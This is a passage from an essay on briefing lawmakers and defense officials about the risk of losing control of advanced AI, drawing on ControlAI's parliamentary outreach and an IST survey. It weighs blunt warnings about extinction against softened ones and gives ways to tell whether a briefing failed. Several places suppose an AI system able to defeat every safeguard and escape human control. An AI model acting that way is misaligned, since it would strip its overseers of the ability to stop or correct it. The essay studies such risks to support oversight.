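*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's briefings of British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of the lawmakers the group met then publicly backed a campaign that acknowledged concern about extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced AI, although people had warned the group that lawmakers would never support such strong wording. She opens by handing the lawmaker a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should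 be a global priority, and lets them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it. If she opened with the claim alone, a listener would ask her to prove it.

Her experience shows that the word "extinction" need not end a conversation, but no comparable group heard a milder version, so it's unclear whether bluntness works better than caution. The lawmakers had also agreed to meet, and supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment than moving money between programs. A defense ministry may also react differently than legislators did.

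The stronger argument for bluntness is that officials choose remedies to fit the danger they have heard about, and a softened briefing can mislead them. An official who hears only about unreliable supply software will pay for tests and a manual backup, which would do little against a system that could defeat every safeguard. He may then believe he has dealt with loss of control. If the briefer privately feared extinction and left it out, he misled the official, even though everything he said was true.

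The argument for prohibiting superintelligent AI worldwide also depends on the worst case. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for this prohibition, and nobody would propose it because of errors in a stockpile. Climate history gives some support to the worry about half-measures, since the military kept protecting its bases after it dropped most of its emission targets. The generals' modest wording may not be the reason, though.

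These points are a good reason never to hide the worst case, but a weaker reason to lead with it every time. The official who fields supply software can't ban superintelligence, so a frightening briefing would leave him with the same choice as before. A legislator can vote on a ban or a treaty, so for her the possibility of extinction may be the most important part of the briefing. Briefers also have to be plain about the doubts. The 2023 statement calls extinction a risk worth reducing and gives no probability, so a briefer who uses it to say that extinction is likely goes beyond what the signatories endorsed.

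### When a briefing has failed

García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so she looks for actions, such as a public endorsement or an introduction to a colleague. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 11 British members of Parliament went further and sponsored an amendment to create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk, though the House had not yet considered it when the article appeared.

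The most likely failure in a defense ministry is that officials agree loss of control is serious but give nobody responsibility or a budget for it. In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), thought the respondents had largely judged the danger correctly, but that "reaching the right verdict has been insufficient to galvanize progress." The IST essay *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, whose author also co-wrote the warning paper, complains that people mention loss of control "to signal sophistication at a conference before moving on."

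An official who asks for another study may be politely refusing. The briefer can find out by asking which result would change the decision and whether it will arrive before the system is in use. The Federation of American Scientists recommends similar questions to policymakers. If the official has no answer, the study is probably a way to postpone the matter.

A briefing can fail even when the official responds with enthusiasm. He may retell it as a story about China and ask for money to build a faster system. He may start calling every software fault a loss of control. Or he may support the idea but be unable to explain it to his own superior, so it will go no further than his office.

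The best way to check whether the briefing worked is to see what the agents are permitted to do after the March decision. If they can issue orders on their own and nobody has run the manual drill, the briefing failed, even if the meeting went well. If the official has put someone in charge, the briefer should ask whether that person can suspend the agents. Someone who can only write reports will first have to brief a person with that authority.
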